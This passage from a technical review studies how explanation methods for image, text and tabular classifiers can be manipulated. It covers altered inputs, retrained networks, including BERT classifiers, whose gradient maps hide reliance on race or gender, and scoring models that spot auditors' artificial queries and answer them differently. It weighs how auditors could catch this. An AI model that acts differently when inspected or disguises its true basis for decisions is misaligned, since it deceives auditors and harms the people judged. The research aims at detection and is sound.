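Since transfer is low, one defence is to run several complementary methods on every image. Zhang and colleagues propose this but leave two difficulties unsolved. The methods already give different maps for clean images, so it is hard to combine them in a way that singles out altered images without raising false alarms. An adversary who knows about the defence can also target all of the methods together.

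Their results for a different kind of detector show how serious the second difficulty can be. Feature squeezing compares the model's prediction for an image with its predictions for simplified copies, for example with fewer colours or some blurring, and flags the image if they differ. Depending on the type of simplification, it caught 75% to 99% of the images aimed at MASK or RTS. When the adversary took feature squeezing into account, it caught only 3% to 52%, and the explanations remained almost as misleading as before. Feature squeezing does not compare explanations, so we cannot use these figures to predict how well a comparison of methods would detect such attacks. But they show that a high detection rate against an adversary who ignores the detector is weak evidence that it will work against one who takes it into account.

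### Averaging the methods

Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, tested several methods together against an informed adversary. They averaged the heat maps from the plain gradient, LRP and guided backpropagation (a version of the gradient that passes only positive signals backwards through the network), after scaling each map so that its scores summed to one. Averaging avoided having to decide how much disagreement between methods is too much. The test used VGG16, an older image classifier, and 100 ImageNet photographs.

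In this study, the prediction stays the same and the explanation changes. The adversary tries to make the heat map of one image look like that of a different image, the false target. The adversary knows the model's weights, the explanation methods and each one's share in the average, but cannot change the model.

Before testing the average, Rieger and Hansen tested whether an attack on one method transfers to another. They altered 100 images to push their guided backpropagation maps towards a false target, then explained the same images with LRP. For most images, the LRP map moved less towards the target than the guided backpropagation map did. Both methods pass information backwards through the network, so even a closely related second method can sometimes expose an altered image.

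For the average, they measured how much the alteration increased the heat map's correlation with the false target and the overlap between the top 10% of pixels in each. In a second test, the adversary tried to make the map show nothing in a central square, and they recorded the share of the original relevance that remained there.

| Explanation under attack | Gain in correlation | Gain in top-10% overlap | Relevance left in the square |
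|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.74 | 0.40 | 6% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.77 | 0.42 | 2% |
| LRP | 0.81 | 0.49 | 1% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.82 | 0.47 | 4% |
| Average of the first three | 0.54 | 0.24 | 14% |

The average did better than every single method in each column, but it reduced the manipulation without preventing it. The adversary's gain of 0.54 was still between two thirds and three quarters of its gain against a single method. In the second test, the adversary removed 86% of the relevance from the square, so a reader would hardly see that the centre of the image had mattered. Rieger and Hansen conclude that averaging makes explanations robust even when the adversary knows how it works, which is a stronger claim than these figures support.

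The images altered to manipulate the average differed from the originals by less than half as much as those altered to manipulate any single method. Rieger and Hansen take this as more evidence that the average is hard to manipulate, but it may also mean that the adversary stopped too early and could have changed the images further. A test that allowed the same amount of change in every attack would settle this.

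All three methods in the average also work by backpropagation, so they all depend on how signals travel backwards through the same layers. The test therefore doesn't show what would happen to an average that included a perturbation method such as occlusion. The team left integrated gradients out of the average because it takes about thirty times as much computation.

### What averaging can and cannot correct

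Rieger and Hansen also give a mathematical argument for averaging. Suppose that an image has a true explanation t, that J methods give explanations e₁, …, e_J, and that ē is their average. The error of an explanation is its squared distance from t. Each method's deviation from the truth splits into two parts:

eⱼ − t = (eⱼ − ē) + (ē − t)

Squaring this gives the square of each part plus a cross term, 2(eⱼ − ē) · (ē − t). The deviations eⱼ − ē sum to zero over the methods, because ē is their average, so the cross terms cancel. What remains is:

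(1/J) Σ ‖eⱼ − t‖² = ‖ē − t‖² + (1/J) Σ ‖eⱼ − ē‖²

The methods' mean error equals the error of their averaged output plus the spread among their outputs. The spread cannot be negative, so the averaged output's error is never larger than the mean error, and it is smaller whenever the methods disagree. The best single method can still have a smaller error than the averaged output.

The spread also measures disagreement. An auditor can calculate it, but not the error of the average, which depends on the unknown t. This matters for detecting tampering. Suppose the true share of relevance on the main object in a photograph is 0.9, and three methods estimate it at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7.

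| Case | Scores from the three methods | Mean error | Error of the average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.097 | 0.090 | 0.007 |
| One method misled | 0.5, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.297 | 0.250 | 0.047 |
| All methods misled equally | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.497 | 0.490 | 0.007 |

When the adversary misleads one method, the spread becomes seven times as large, and an auditor who knows its usual size would notice. When the adversary lowers all three scores by the same amount, the error of the average is more than five times what it was for the clean image, but the spread doesn't change. Averaging doesn't remove an error that all the methods share, and measuring disagreement doesn't detect it. Most of the error on the clean image is also shared, because all three methods underestimate the object.

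The middle row also shows that averaging can hide disagreement. The average falls from 0.6 to 0.4, but a reader who sees only that number can't tell that one method disagreed sharply with the other two. An auditor who wants a warning should keep the separate maps. An earlier version of the paper, *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (Rieger and Hansen, 2019), did use the disagreement. In one variant, Rieger and Hansen divided the average at each pixel by the spread there, which gives less weight to areas where the methods conflict. On clean images, this variant identified important regions slightly better than the simple average in most of the networks they tried. They did not test it against an adversary because optimising an attack on it is awkward, which also makes its robustness hard to judge.

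### Training a detector on the explanations

A defender can train a classifier to recognise which combinations of explanations are normal, instead of choosing a measure of disagreement in advance. This is one way to handle the fact that methods differ even on clean images, because the classifier is trained on many such images. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) built one such system, X-Ensemble, in *Interpretability is a Kind of Safety*. It explains each image with the plain gradient, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and LRP. A separate neural network processes each of the four resulting maps, and a fifth processes the image itself. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, combines the five results and classifies the image as clean or altered.

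The team tested the detector on Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of objects). They scored it by AUC, the probability that the detector rates a random altered image as more suspicious than a random clean one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. Against adversaries who knew the image classifier but not the detector, AUC was between 0.98 and 1.00 on both datasets. When the adversary had prepared the images on a substitute classifier, AUC ranged from 0.88 to 1.00 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.79 to 0.99 on CIFAR-10. The detector also performed well on several kinds of alteration it had not been trained on, though AUC fell to about 0.82 when the adversary changed only a few pixels.

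These results are good, but they are only indirect evidence about disagreement between methods. The altered images were ordinary adversarial images, whose makers had not tried to control the explanations. The component that examined only the image, without any explanation, scored between 0.83 and 1.00 on CIFAR-10. In most cases, one component alone did slightly better than the whole system. Wang, Wu and colleagues say they combined the components mainly for reliability, since no single one was best against every kind of alteration. The random forest may detect an altered image because two maps conflict or because one map looks strange by itself, and the scores do not distinguish between these cases.

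The team also tested attacks on the detector itself. Of the images designed to fool one component, 26% to 45% got past the complete detector. On Fashion-MNIST, 93% of the images aimed at the integrated-gradients component also fooled the LRP component, compared with 63% on CIFAR-10. This is much more transfer than Zhang and colleagues found between their four methods, and it fits the close relationship between LRP and the gradient methods. But only about 10% of the images that escaped detection also caused the classifier to make a mistake, so fooling both was considerably harder.

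In the hardest test, the adversary tried to fool the classifier and the components at the same time. X-Ensemble still classified 87% to 90% of the Fashion-MNIST images and 67% to 71% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 90% and 82% of clean images. On a 20-class selection from ImageNet, it classified 72% to 83% correctly, compared with 89% of clean images. X-Ensemble also randomly changes suspicious pixels before classifying an image again, so these figures do not measure detection alone.

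The adversary in this test also did not target the LRP component, because the team's attack method could not handle it. Rieger and Hansen did manipulate LRP maps, however, so an adversary who could target every component might do better against X-Ensemble than these figures suggest.

### Methods that resist, and whether to believe them

Rieger and Hansen and Wang, Wu and colleagues compare only methods that rely on backpropagation. He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, also included perturbation methods. They altered images so that the plain gradient or integrated gradients would highlight a square in the top left corner, while the prediction stayed the same. They then explained these images with nine other methods, including occlusion, KernelSHAP, LIME and Anchor. Anchor searches for a set of features sufficient to keep the prediction, and has a formal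 guarantee of stability.

Most of the methods, including some that never use gradients, produced maps that moved towards the false square. LIME and Anchor were exceptions on CIFAR-10, but the paper reports no such exceptions on Tiny ImageNet, which has larger images and 200 classes. Overall, perturbation methods were harder to mislead than gradient methods, but a method from a different family could still be misled.

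The formula for occlusion shows why. Write x̃ for the altered image, and suppose that f(x̃) = f(x), so that the model's output is unchanged. The score of patch i then changes by:

f(x without i) − f(x̃ without i)

The occlusion map can change only if the alteration affects the model's output when a patch is hidden. An adversary who targets the gradient does not directly control these outputs, but hiding a single patch leaves most of the alteration in place, so it may well affect them. LIME hides many segments at once, which removes more of the alteration from each copy and might explain its resistance. But KernelSHAP also hides many segments at once and is not resistant, so this cannot be the whole reason.

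These results appear to conflict with the low transfer that Zhang and colleagues found. Part of the difference may be that their images also changed the prediction, so any method that follows the output would be explaining a different prediction. The measure may also matter. He and colleagues tracked the mean squared difference between each map and the false target, and Rieger and Hansen noticed informally that this measure poorly matches visible changes in heat maps.

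If LIME resists and the plain gradient does not, their disagreement warns the auditor. It doesn't show that LIME's explanation is right, because He and colleagues found that the two methods that resisted were not especially faithful. They first measured faithfulness by comprehensiveness, which is how much the model's score falls when each method's top tenth of features is removed. On CIFAR-10, the score fell by 27% to 53%, depending on the method, but it fell by 65% when a random tenth was removed. By this test, a random choice of features would be the best explanation. The likely cause is that removing features creates unrealistic images. A program for spotting unusual inputs flagged 64% of these images, compared with 10% of the original test images.

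The team therefore designed tests that use a known trend. In one, they trained a network to associate a small white square with a particular class and saved copies of the network during training. As the network comes to rely on the square, the pixels that a faithful method ranks highest should cover more of it. The score is the correlation between these two trends. A second test shows the trained network increasingly large parts of the square. A third compares changes in the explanations with changes in the network's error during ordinary training.

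Occlusion averaged 0.71 over the three tests on CIFAR-10, integrated gradients 0.62, LIME 0.51 and Anchor 0.23. A map that stays stable when the image is altered is not by itself trustworthy, because a method that returned the same map for every image would be perfectly stable but useless.

### Adversaries who know the defence

Rieger and Hansen gave their adversary full knowledge of the average. Baniecki and Biecek therefore slightly overstate the gap in their later survey when they describe attacks designed to get around defences of explanations as "currently unexplored".

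Other tests with informed adversaries have had mixed but fairly encouraging results. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) describes using a statistical test to smooth the map from a single method. The smoothed maps remained very different from the false target even when the adversary knew the defence's exact settings. *PASA* (2024) detects altered images from the sensitivity of a model's predictions and attributions. When the adversary targeted both, its performance fell and the attributions of altered images came to resemble those of natural ones, but enough of a difference remained for it to stay competitive with other detectors.

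Both defences make it harder to mislead one method or one detector, which is a different task from detecting disagreement between two methods. None of the experiments described here attacked a gradient method and a perturbation method together, then compared the methods' disagreement on the altered images with their disagreement on clean ones. Low transfer shows that a second method can often expose an image altered to mislead the first, but not how often it would expose an image altered to mislead both.

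## Retrained classifiers whose gradients mislead

An adversary who alters images must alter each one separately, but a model's owner can retrain the weights once and change the explanations for every input, including inputs the owner has never seen. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) retrained image classifiers this way in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, and Wang and colleagues did the same with text classifiers. In both cases, accuracy barely changed but the gradient explanations became false.

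### Three altered image classifiers

Heo and colleagues' motivating example is a network that predicts people's income. LRP initially gave high scores to race and sex. After the team retrained the network, LRP no longer did, and accuracy was essentially unchanged. They argue that a regulator who receives only the retrained network has no way to detect the bias.

Their main experiments used VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, three ready-made networks that sort photographs into 1,000 classes. They retrained each network to stay accurate while changing the maps from either LRP or Grad-CAM in one of four ways:

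- The map highlights the frame of every image.
- The pixels that originally ranked highest receive low scores.
- The map's centre of mass moves away from where it was.
- In images that show both an elephant and a fire engine, the maps for the two classes change places.

The original networks classified 72% to 76% of test images correctly. Across the 24 altered versions, accuracy fell by 1.6 percentage points on average and by 3.1 at most. A regulator who saw only the altered network would find nothing odd about its accuracy. But two networks with similar accuracy can misclassify different images, and the team did not report how many individual predictions changed.

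### How a slope can change when a prediction does not

A classifier can separate the same test images equally well with differently shaped boundaries between classes, and the gradient depends on the shape. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes an even simpler route. Most classifiers compute a score zᵢ for each class and convert the scores to probabilities with the softmax function:

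pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If the owner adds the same function q(x) to every class score, a factor of exp(q(x)) appears above and below the line and cancels. The probabilities stay exactly the same, but the gradient of each score changes:

∂(zᵢ + q) / ∂x = ∂zᵢ / ∂x + ∂q / ∂x

Since q can be any function, the gradients of the scores can have any pattern. Suppose a classifier with two classes has scores 2x₁ and 0, so that only x₁ affects the probabilities. Adding 5x₂ to both scores changes no probability. But at the input (1, 1) with a zero baseline, gradient × input, occlusion, integrated gradients and the Shapley value then all give (2, 5) for the first class. Gradient and perturbation methods therefore both rank x₂ as the most important input, although it affects no prediction.

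Adding more methods would not help here, because they would all explain the same misleading number. Explaining a probability, or the difference between two class scores, which is still 2x₁, avoids the problem. Heo and colleagues explained class scores, so this problem may account for some of their results. It can't explain all such changes, because *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) finds that an owner can make a network reproduce arbitrary maps without changing its probabilities on any of the data.

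### Transfer between gradient methods

Heo and colleagues measured transfer by counting the images on which each method's map changed in the intended way by more than a threshold. They chose the thresholds by looking at examples. The table gives the results for VGG19. The first three rows are based on 10,000 ordinary photographs, and the results for swapped maps on 200 composites of elephant and fire engine pictures.

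| Intended change | Aimed at LRP: LRP changed | Aimed at LRP: Grad-CAM changed | Aimed at Grad-CAM: Grad-CAM changed | Aimed at Grad-CAM: LRP changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight the frame | 87.5% | 0.8% | 89.2% | 5.8% |
| Lower the top pixels | 96.3% | 31.5% | 96.0% | 30.9% |
| Move the centre | 99.9% | 49.9% | 81.0% | 66.3% |
| Swap: map for elephant | 94.5% | 96.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Swap: map for fire engine | 95.0% | 96.5% | 70.0% | 1.0% |

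When the team aimed the swap at LRP, the swap also changed the Grad-CAM map for the elephant on 96.5% of the images, so both maps must have changed on at least 91% of them. An auditor who ran both methods would usually find that they agreed in highlighting the fire engine as the evidence for an elephant.

The swap aimed at Grad-CAM barely changed LRP. For the elephant, this is weak evidence about transfer, because the attempt failed on Grad-CAM too. The fire engine is a fairer test. For it, Grad-CAM changed on 70% of the images and LRP on 1%, so an auditor comparing the two methods would see them conflict on most of the images.

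Changes aimed at LRP do not always spread to Grad-CAM, and changes aimed at Grad-CAM sometimes spread to LRP. When the goal was to highlight the frame, a change aimed at LRP hardly affected Grad-CAM. When the goal was to move the centre, a change aimed at Grad-CAM also altered LRP on two thirds of the images. The results also depend on the network. On ResNet50, the swap aimed at LRP succeeded more often on Grad-CAM (90.5% for the elephant) than on LRP itself (34%), and on DenseNet121 neither swap succeeded on more than 4% of images.

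Rieger and Hansen later wrote that changes to the weights generalise to all the methods Heo and colleagues considered, which is a stronger claim than these figures support. Heo and colleagues attribute the transfer partly to the methods' shared use of gradients in some form, but they do not explain why it is uneven. An auditor cannot know which method the owner targeted, so agreement between LRP and Grad-CAM is weak evidence that either is right.

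Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, repeated the manipulation on ResNet-18 networks, this time pushing the plain gradient towards the top left corner of every image. In two of their datasets, they knew which pixels indicated the class. One had images of a digit on a cluttered background. The other had chest X-rays with a faint patch of noise on every healthy patient's image, and the network relied on the patch so completely that moving it to the other class cut accuracy from 100% to 0%. They scored each method by overlap, which is the number of pixels in both its map and the correct region divided by the number in at least one of them, so a perfect map scores 1.

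| Method | Digits, unaltered | Digits, altered | X-rays, unaltered | X-rays, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.117 | 0.002 | 0.017 | 0.000 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.252 | 0.158 | 0.045 | 0.000 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.295 | 0.040 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| FullGrad | 0.389 | 0.333 | 0.528 | 0.004 |
| DiET | 0.461 | 0.454 | 0.821 | 0.631 |

On the digits, the change aimed at the plain gradient also ruined Grad-CAM and weakened SmoothGrad. FullGrad, which adds gradient information from the network's inner layers, resisted the change well on the digits but failed on the X-rays, so a method's resistance on one dataset does not reliably predict its resistance on another. The other three gradient methods were nearly useless on the X-rays even before the change, so their low scores afterwards are little evidence of its effect.

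DiET, Bhalla and colleagues' own method, resisted the manipulation best. It searches for the smallest set of pixels that preserves the output when a uniform colour replaces all the others, so it relies on erasure rather than gradients. It also retunes the network so that erasing irrelevant pixels does not disrupt its predictions. The auditor therefore needs training data and full access to the model, and ends up explaining a modified copy. The copies made the same predictions as the altered networks on 97% to 100% of images, which is reassuring, but Heo and colleagues showed that networks with similar accuracy can have very different explanations.

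Others have found similar transfer with different kinds of tampering. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2025) used colour shifts to distort Grad-CAM maps in federated learning, where many participants train one model together. The maps from three other methods also changed, while the predictions did not. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between the original and altered maps was 0.22 for the plain gradient, 0.32 for DeepLIFT and 0.51 for integrated gradients. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) applied Heo and colleagues' approach to methods that describe a network's internal parts instead of scoring its inputs.

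### Checking a map by deleting pixels

Retraining might have changed what the network uses, in which case the new maps would be correct. Heo and colleagues tested this on DenseNet121, using the version that lowered the scores of the top pixels in Grad-CAM. They deleted pixels from 10,000 images, starting with the highest-ranked, and recorded how far the score for the predicted class fell. The usual summary of such a test is the average fall over L deletion steps:

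AOPC = (1 / (L + 1)) × Σₖ (f(x) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)), for k = 0, …, L

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k steps, and x⁽⁰⁾ is the intact image. A map that ranks the important pixels first makes the score fall quickly and gives a high AOPC. The following example calculation uses invented numbers for an image with an initial score of 0.9.

| Order of deletion | Score after 1, 2 and 3 steps | AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| Original map | 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.45 |
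| Random | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Altered map | 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.05 |

The real results followed the same order. Deleting pixels by the original map's ranking destroyed the original and retrained networks' predictions at almost the same rate, so the retrained network still relied on much the same parts of each image. Deleting them by the altered map's ranking did less damage than deleting them at random. The perturbation test therefore contradicted the altered gradient map, as the hypothesis about comparing families of methods predicts.

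The regulator in the income example would not have the original map, but could still compare the submitted map with random deletion, which requires only the submitted network. Heo and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic when they say that a regulator could detect nothing. However, honest maps can fail the same test, as they did when He and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10. In Heo and colleagues' experiment, the original map beat random deletion, which shows that the test was working. A regulator could look for a similar control by checking whether an occlusion map of the same network beats random deletion. If it does and the submitted gradient map does not, the gradient map is probably false.

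This was also a favourable case for the check, because the retraining had lowered the scores of exactly the pixels that mattered most. A map that ranked half of the important pixels near the top and the rest low might still beat random deletion.

Two later papers question deletion tests more generally. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) repeats the concern about unrealistic images. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) argues that such tests are unsuitable for networks retrained to mislead, because they measure sensitivity to missing pixels rather than vulnerability to manipulated activations. This objection is fair if the aim is to find which method best resists retraining. But an auditor wants to know whether a particular map matches what the network uses, and deletion tests are directly relevant to that question.

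Heo and colleagues also tried to expose an altered ResNet50 by adding random noise to its weights. Its accuracy declined in much the same way as the original's, and its LRP maps remained misleading. Training a network to withstand adversarial images did not prevent the manipulation either. Grad-CAM could still be manipulated even though it had passed an earlier sanity check, which tests whether a method's maps change when someone randomises the network's weights. Passing shows that the maps depend on the weights, and the owner exploits this dependence. Heo and colleagues recommend testing explanation methods against deliberate retraining as well. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, includes such a test in its catalogue of ways to evaluate them.

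### Text classifiers with a misleading component

Wang and colleagues worked with BERT, a language model that developers retrain for particular tasks. When they tried to retrain text classifiers directly, as Heo and colleagues had done with image classifiers, accuracy fell noticeably. They therefore combined each classifier with a small second network whose output hardly favours any class but changes steeply in response to tiny changes in certain words. The combined classifier's predictions come almost entirely from the original classifier, while its gradients come mostly from the added network.

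The altered classifier made the same prediction as the original 99% of the time when sorting film reviews into positive and negative, and 98% of the time when judging whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, the added network responded to the first word of the text. The table shows how often each method named that word as the most important, before and after the change.

| Task | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
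|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8.3% → 99.5% | 7.9% → 98.3% | 2.2% → 2.8% |
| Sentence pairs | 0.6% → 98.3% | 1.1% → 97.1% | 0.3% → 2.5% |
| Question answering | 0.5% → 49.0% | 0.4% → 62.7% | 5.6% → 5.6% |
| Biographies | 5.8% → 97.4% | 6.4% → 87.9% | 1.0% → 2.9% |

A second version that favoured stop words, such as "the" and "of", gave similar results. On the film reviews, the plain gradient ranked a stop word first 97.2% of the time, up from 13.9%, while integrated gradients stayed at 10.0%.

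On at least 96.7% of the reviews, then, the plain gradient ranked the first word highest and integrated gradients did not. The plain gradient would look suspicious even on its own, since nobody expects the first word to decide almost every review, so a model owner trying to hide something would need a more plausible false explanation.

In the text classifiers, SmoothGrad was almost as easy to mislead as the plain gradient, which conflicts with what Heo and colleagues found. To mislead SmoothGrad on VGG19, they had to give up about 10 points of top-5 accuracy (how often the correct class is among the network's five best guesses) before the maps looked convincingly wrong. They concluded that methods which combine gradients from many points are much harder to mislead. One likely reason for the text-classifier result is that SmoothGrad averages gradients at points close to the input, which doesn't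 help if the gradient is misleading at all of them.

### Why integrated gradients held up

Wang and colleagues argue that integrated gradients is resistant because it satisfies implementation invariance, meaning that it gives identical attributions for models with identical outputs. The altered and original classifiers' outputs are not quite identical, but Wang and colleagues argue that they are close enough for integrated gradients to give similar results.

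This cannot be the full explanation, because the plain gradient is implementation invariant too. Invariance guarantees equal attributions only when the outputs are exactly equal. What distinguishes integrated gradients is the distance over which it averages. Suppose the owner adds a fast, shallow wave to a function of one input:

g(x) = 0.01 × sin(10,000x)

The wave never changes the output by more than 0.01, but its slope can reach 100, which would dominate the plain gradient. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives g(x) − g(0), which is at most 0.01 in size, because the rising and falling parts of the wave cancel.

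When the input has many words, this protection covers only the sum of the scores, and a stronger version of the manipulation shows that individual scores can change. Wang and colleagues also retrained the original part of the classifier to have small gradients, so that they would interfere less with the gradients of the added part. Integrated gradients then ranked the first word as most important in 47.8% of the film reviews, while accuracy fell by 0.3 points. On the sentence pairs, the same step raised the figure only to 5.6%.

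Comparing the two methods would detect even the stronger version. The plain gradient picked out the first word in 99.7% of the reviews, so it differed from integrated gradients on more than half of them. But an auditor who used only integrated gradients would get a misleading answer about half the time.

Counting only the top word can also miss a partial shift. When the team repeated the experiment with an LSTM instead of BERT, integrated gradients ranked the first word highest in slightly fewer reviews than before (3.8%, down from 6.1%), but that word's average share of the total attribution rose from 5% to 18%.

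### Tests that let the gradient choose

Some tests look like perturbation methods because they change the text and rerun the classifier, but they use the gradient to choose which words to change. Input reduction repeatedly removes the word with the lowest gradient score as long as the prediction stays the same, and treats the remaining words as the important ones. On the film reviews, the stop-word version of the manipulation raised the proportion of stop words among the remaining words from 22% to 62%. An auditor who used input reduction to confirm the plain gradient would have relied on the same misleading information twice.

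HotFlip replaces the word with the largest gradient, then the next, until the prediction changes. With the original classifier, one replacement was enough for 31.7% of the reviews. With the version whose gradients favoured the first word, a similar share (31.4%) needed two, because HotFlip typically started with the first word. If replacing the top-ranked word doesn't change the prediction, the gradient has probably ranked that word too high. Deleting pixels exposed the false Grad-CAM map in a similar way.

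### Hiding a gender bias

The last experiment is closer to what a dishonest owner might want. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell from a biography whether its subject was a surgeon or a physician. To encourage it to rely on gender, they removed nine tenths of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data. Then they added the stop-word-favouring component they had already trained on film reviews, and compared the average attribution of gender pronouns such as "he" and "her" with that of the average word.

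| Method | Pronouns, original classifier | Pronouns, altered classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 15% above average | 56% below average |
| SmoothGrad | 17% above average | 51% below average |
| Integrated gradients | 43% above average | 54% above average |

On the original classifier, all three methods gave pronouns more weight than the average word. On the altered one, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad gave pronouns much less weight than average, and only integrated gradients still showed the bias. A majority vote among the three methods would have given the auditor the false answer, so their disagreement was more informative than the majority result.

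An auditor who already suspected gender bias could test for it without attribution methods by swapping the pronouns in each biography and counting the predictions that change. The added component has little influence on predictions, so it should not hide the bias from this test.

Removing the manipulation is harder. Wang and colleagues suggest that further training might remove it, but note that this would also change the underlying classifier. If the explanation then changed, the auditor could not tell whether the training had removed a deception or produced a different model, and the same doubt applies to DiET.

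### The untested prediction about LIME and SHAP

Wang and colleagues predicted that LIME and SHAP would be unaffected, but they did not run either method on the altered classifiers. Both methods depend on a classifier's outputs for sentences with many words missing, so the prediction is plausible if the added component has as little influence on those sentences as on ordinary ones. The 98% and 99% agreement figures come from ordinary sentences and so don't test this condition.

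Even if the prediction is right, SHAP would be a useful second method only where it works on models that nobody has tampered with. On Bhalla and colleagues' unaltered networks, its overlap with the correct pixels was 0.036 for the digits and 0.016 for the X-rays, about what they would expect from random scores. On these tasks, SHAP would have disagreed with any accurate map, whether or not anyone had tampered with the network. They give no SHAP scores for the altered networks, so their experiment does not test the prediction either.

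## Scoring models that behave differently on artificial test inputs

LIME and SHAP query the model on artificial inputs instead of using gradients. These inputs are easy to tell from real ones, so a model can treat them differently from real people. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) exploited this to build scoring models that decided real cases by race or gender alone, while LIME and SHAP mostly attributed the decisions to harmless features.

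### How far the alteration misled each method

The team's three datasets were German Credit, a larger version of COMPAS with 6,172 defendants, and Communities and Crime, which describes 1,994 US communities. The biased rule for COMPAS labelled every African-American defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk. The rule for German Credit used gender, and the rule for Communities and Crime used the share of white residents.

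Each altered model applied the biased rule to inputs that looked real and a harmless rule to the rest. The harmless rule used one or two random features that the team had added to the data, except for German Credit, where it used loan payments as a share of income. The table shows how often the race or gender feature was no longer ranked first in the explanations of held-out records.

| Dataset | LIME, one harmless feature | SHAP, one harmless feature | SHAP, two harmless features |
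|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | – |

When the attack used two harmless features, LIME ranked them first and second for nearly every record. The attack worked less well on SHAP, which Slack and colleagues attribute to the requirement that SHAP's scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for the reference data. When no single feature explains that difference, SHAP tends to spread the credit over several, and race sometimes still ranks first.

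Models built to mislead SHAP also followed the owner's biased rule less consistently than those built to mislead LIME. The LIME models made the same decisions as the biased rule on every held-out record. The SHAP models matched it on 91% of records for COMPAS, 80% for German Credit and 75% for Communities and Crime, so they treated some real cases as artificial and decided them by the harmless rule.

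*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes SHAP and LIME as consistently giving fair-looking explanations of models that discriminate. That is about right for LIME but too strong for SHAP. If SHAP ranks some other feature above race for 84% of defendants, an auditor who examines 20 random cases has only a 3% chance (0.84²⁰) of never seeing race ranked first. But on Communities and Crime, race never ranked first for the model with one harmless feature.

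### Whether comparing LIME with SHAP would raise an alarm

On COMPAS, models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. An auditor who ran both methods would see LIME rank a harmless feature first for nearly every defendant, while SHAP still pointed to race. Models built to fool SHAP also fooled LIME to varying degrees, so comparing the two methods might not expose them. Slack and colleagues did not measure the disagreement or build a model to fool both methods.

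Both methods correctly rank race first for the original race-only rule, so any disagreement about the top feature would be easy to notice. But a realistic model uses many features, and Krishna and colleagues found plenty of disagreement on an ordinary COMPAS network. A stronger sign of tampering would be the same feature replacing race in one method's explanations for nearly every person.

Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, combined LIME and SHAP instead of comparing them. They repeated the COMPAS experiment with nearly identical results, then multiplied each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score, because the two methods fail under different conditions. Slack and colleagues had varied how accurately the altered model recognised artificial inputs, measured by the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect recognition. LIME stayed accurate until F1 reached about 0.8 and then failed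 abruptly, while SHAP began to fail at about 0.45, but gradually. The product stayed accurate until about 0.75 and then declined gradually.

This gain is modest because an owner has no reason to stop at 0.75. Chauhan and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not build an altered model to target the combined method, so their comparison with LIME and SHAP is unfair.

Multiplying the two methods' scores can also hide the conflict that an auditor needs to see. In one of Slack and colleagues' examples, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0.0 after the alteration, while the harmless feature's went from 0.0 to 0.42. Suppose SHAP still gave race −0.40 and the harmless feature 0.02. If LIME's score for race is exactly zero, the product for race is also zero, and the harmless feature ranks first with 0.0084. The separate scores would have exposed the model by showing that the two methods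 disagreed about race.

Counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would reverse a decision, are not a safe second source either. In *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on the Communities and Crime dataset. For these networks, one standard algorithm proposed changes of about 35 units for each of the two groups. After a small, specific adjustment to the favoured group's records, the change it proposed for that group shrank to 1.8 units. Three other algorithms were also vulnerable, though their proposed changes shrank less. These were different models from the ones that misled LIME, so the experiment does not show that one model can mislead both kinds of explanation.

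### What access each comparison needs

The plain gradient needs no artificial inputs, so a gradient method would be the natural check on LIME and SHAP. But computing the gradient requires access to the model's internals, and Slack and colleagues assume an auditor who can only submit inputs and read the decisions, which is common when the model is a trade secret.

Access to the weights would not have made gradient methods useful here. The altered models used a random forest to recognise artificial inputs, and tree models change their output in jumps. The gradient is therefore zero for every feature between jumps and undefined at them. The biased rules also switch abruptly between outputs, so the gradient for race would be zero even without the alteration. Slack and colleagues left open whether gradient methods are vulnerable to a similar alteration.

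| Comparison | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| LIME with SHAP | Many queries, and reference records for SHAP |
| LIME or SHAP with a gradient method | The weights or gradients of a model whose output changes smoothly |
| Behaviour on real inputs with behaviour on artificial ones | Many queries, and a set of realistic records |
| An explanation with the model's decisions on real people | Complete real records and the decisions on them |
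| Decisions for one group with decisions for another | Decisions on real people, and each person's group |

The last comparison needs the least and would have exposed the biased rules immediately, because they gave the two groups opposite decisions. But it doesn't show why the groups get different decisions. An owner can reply that the model relies on some legitimate feature that happens to differ between the groups, and answering that requires some form of attribution.

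### Making the artificial inputs more realistic

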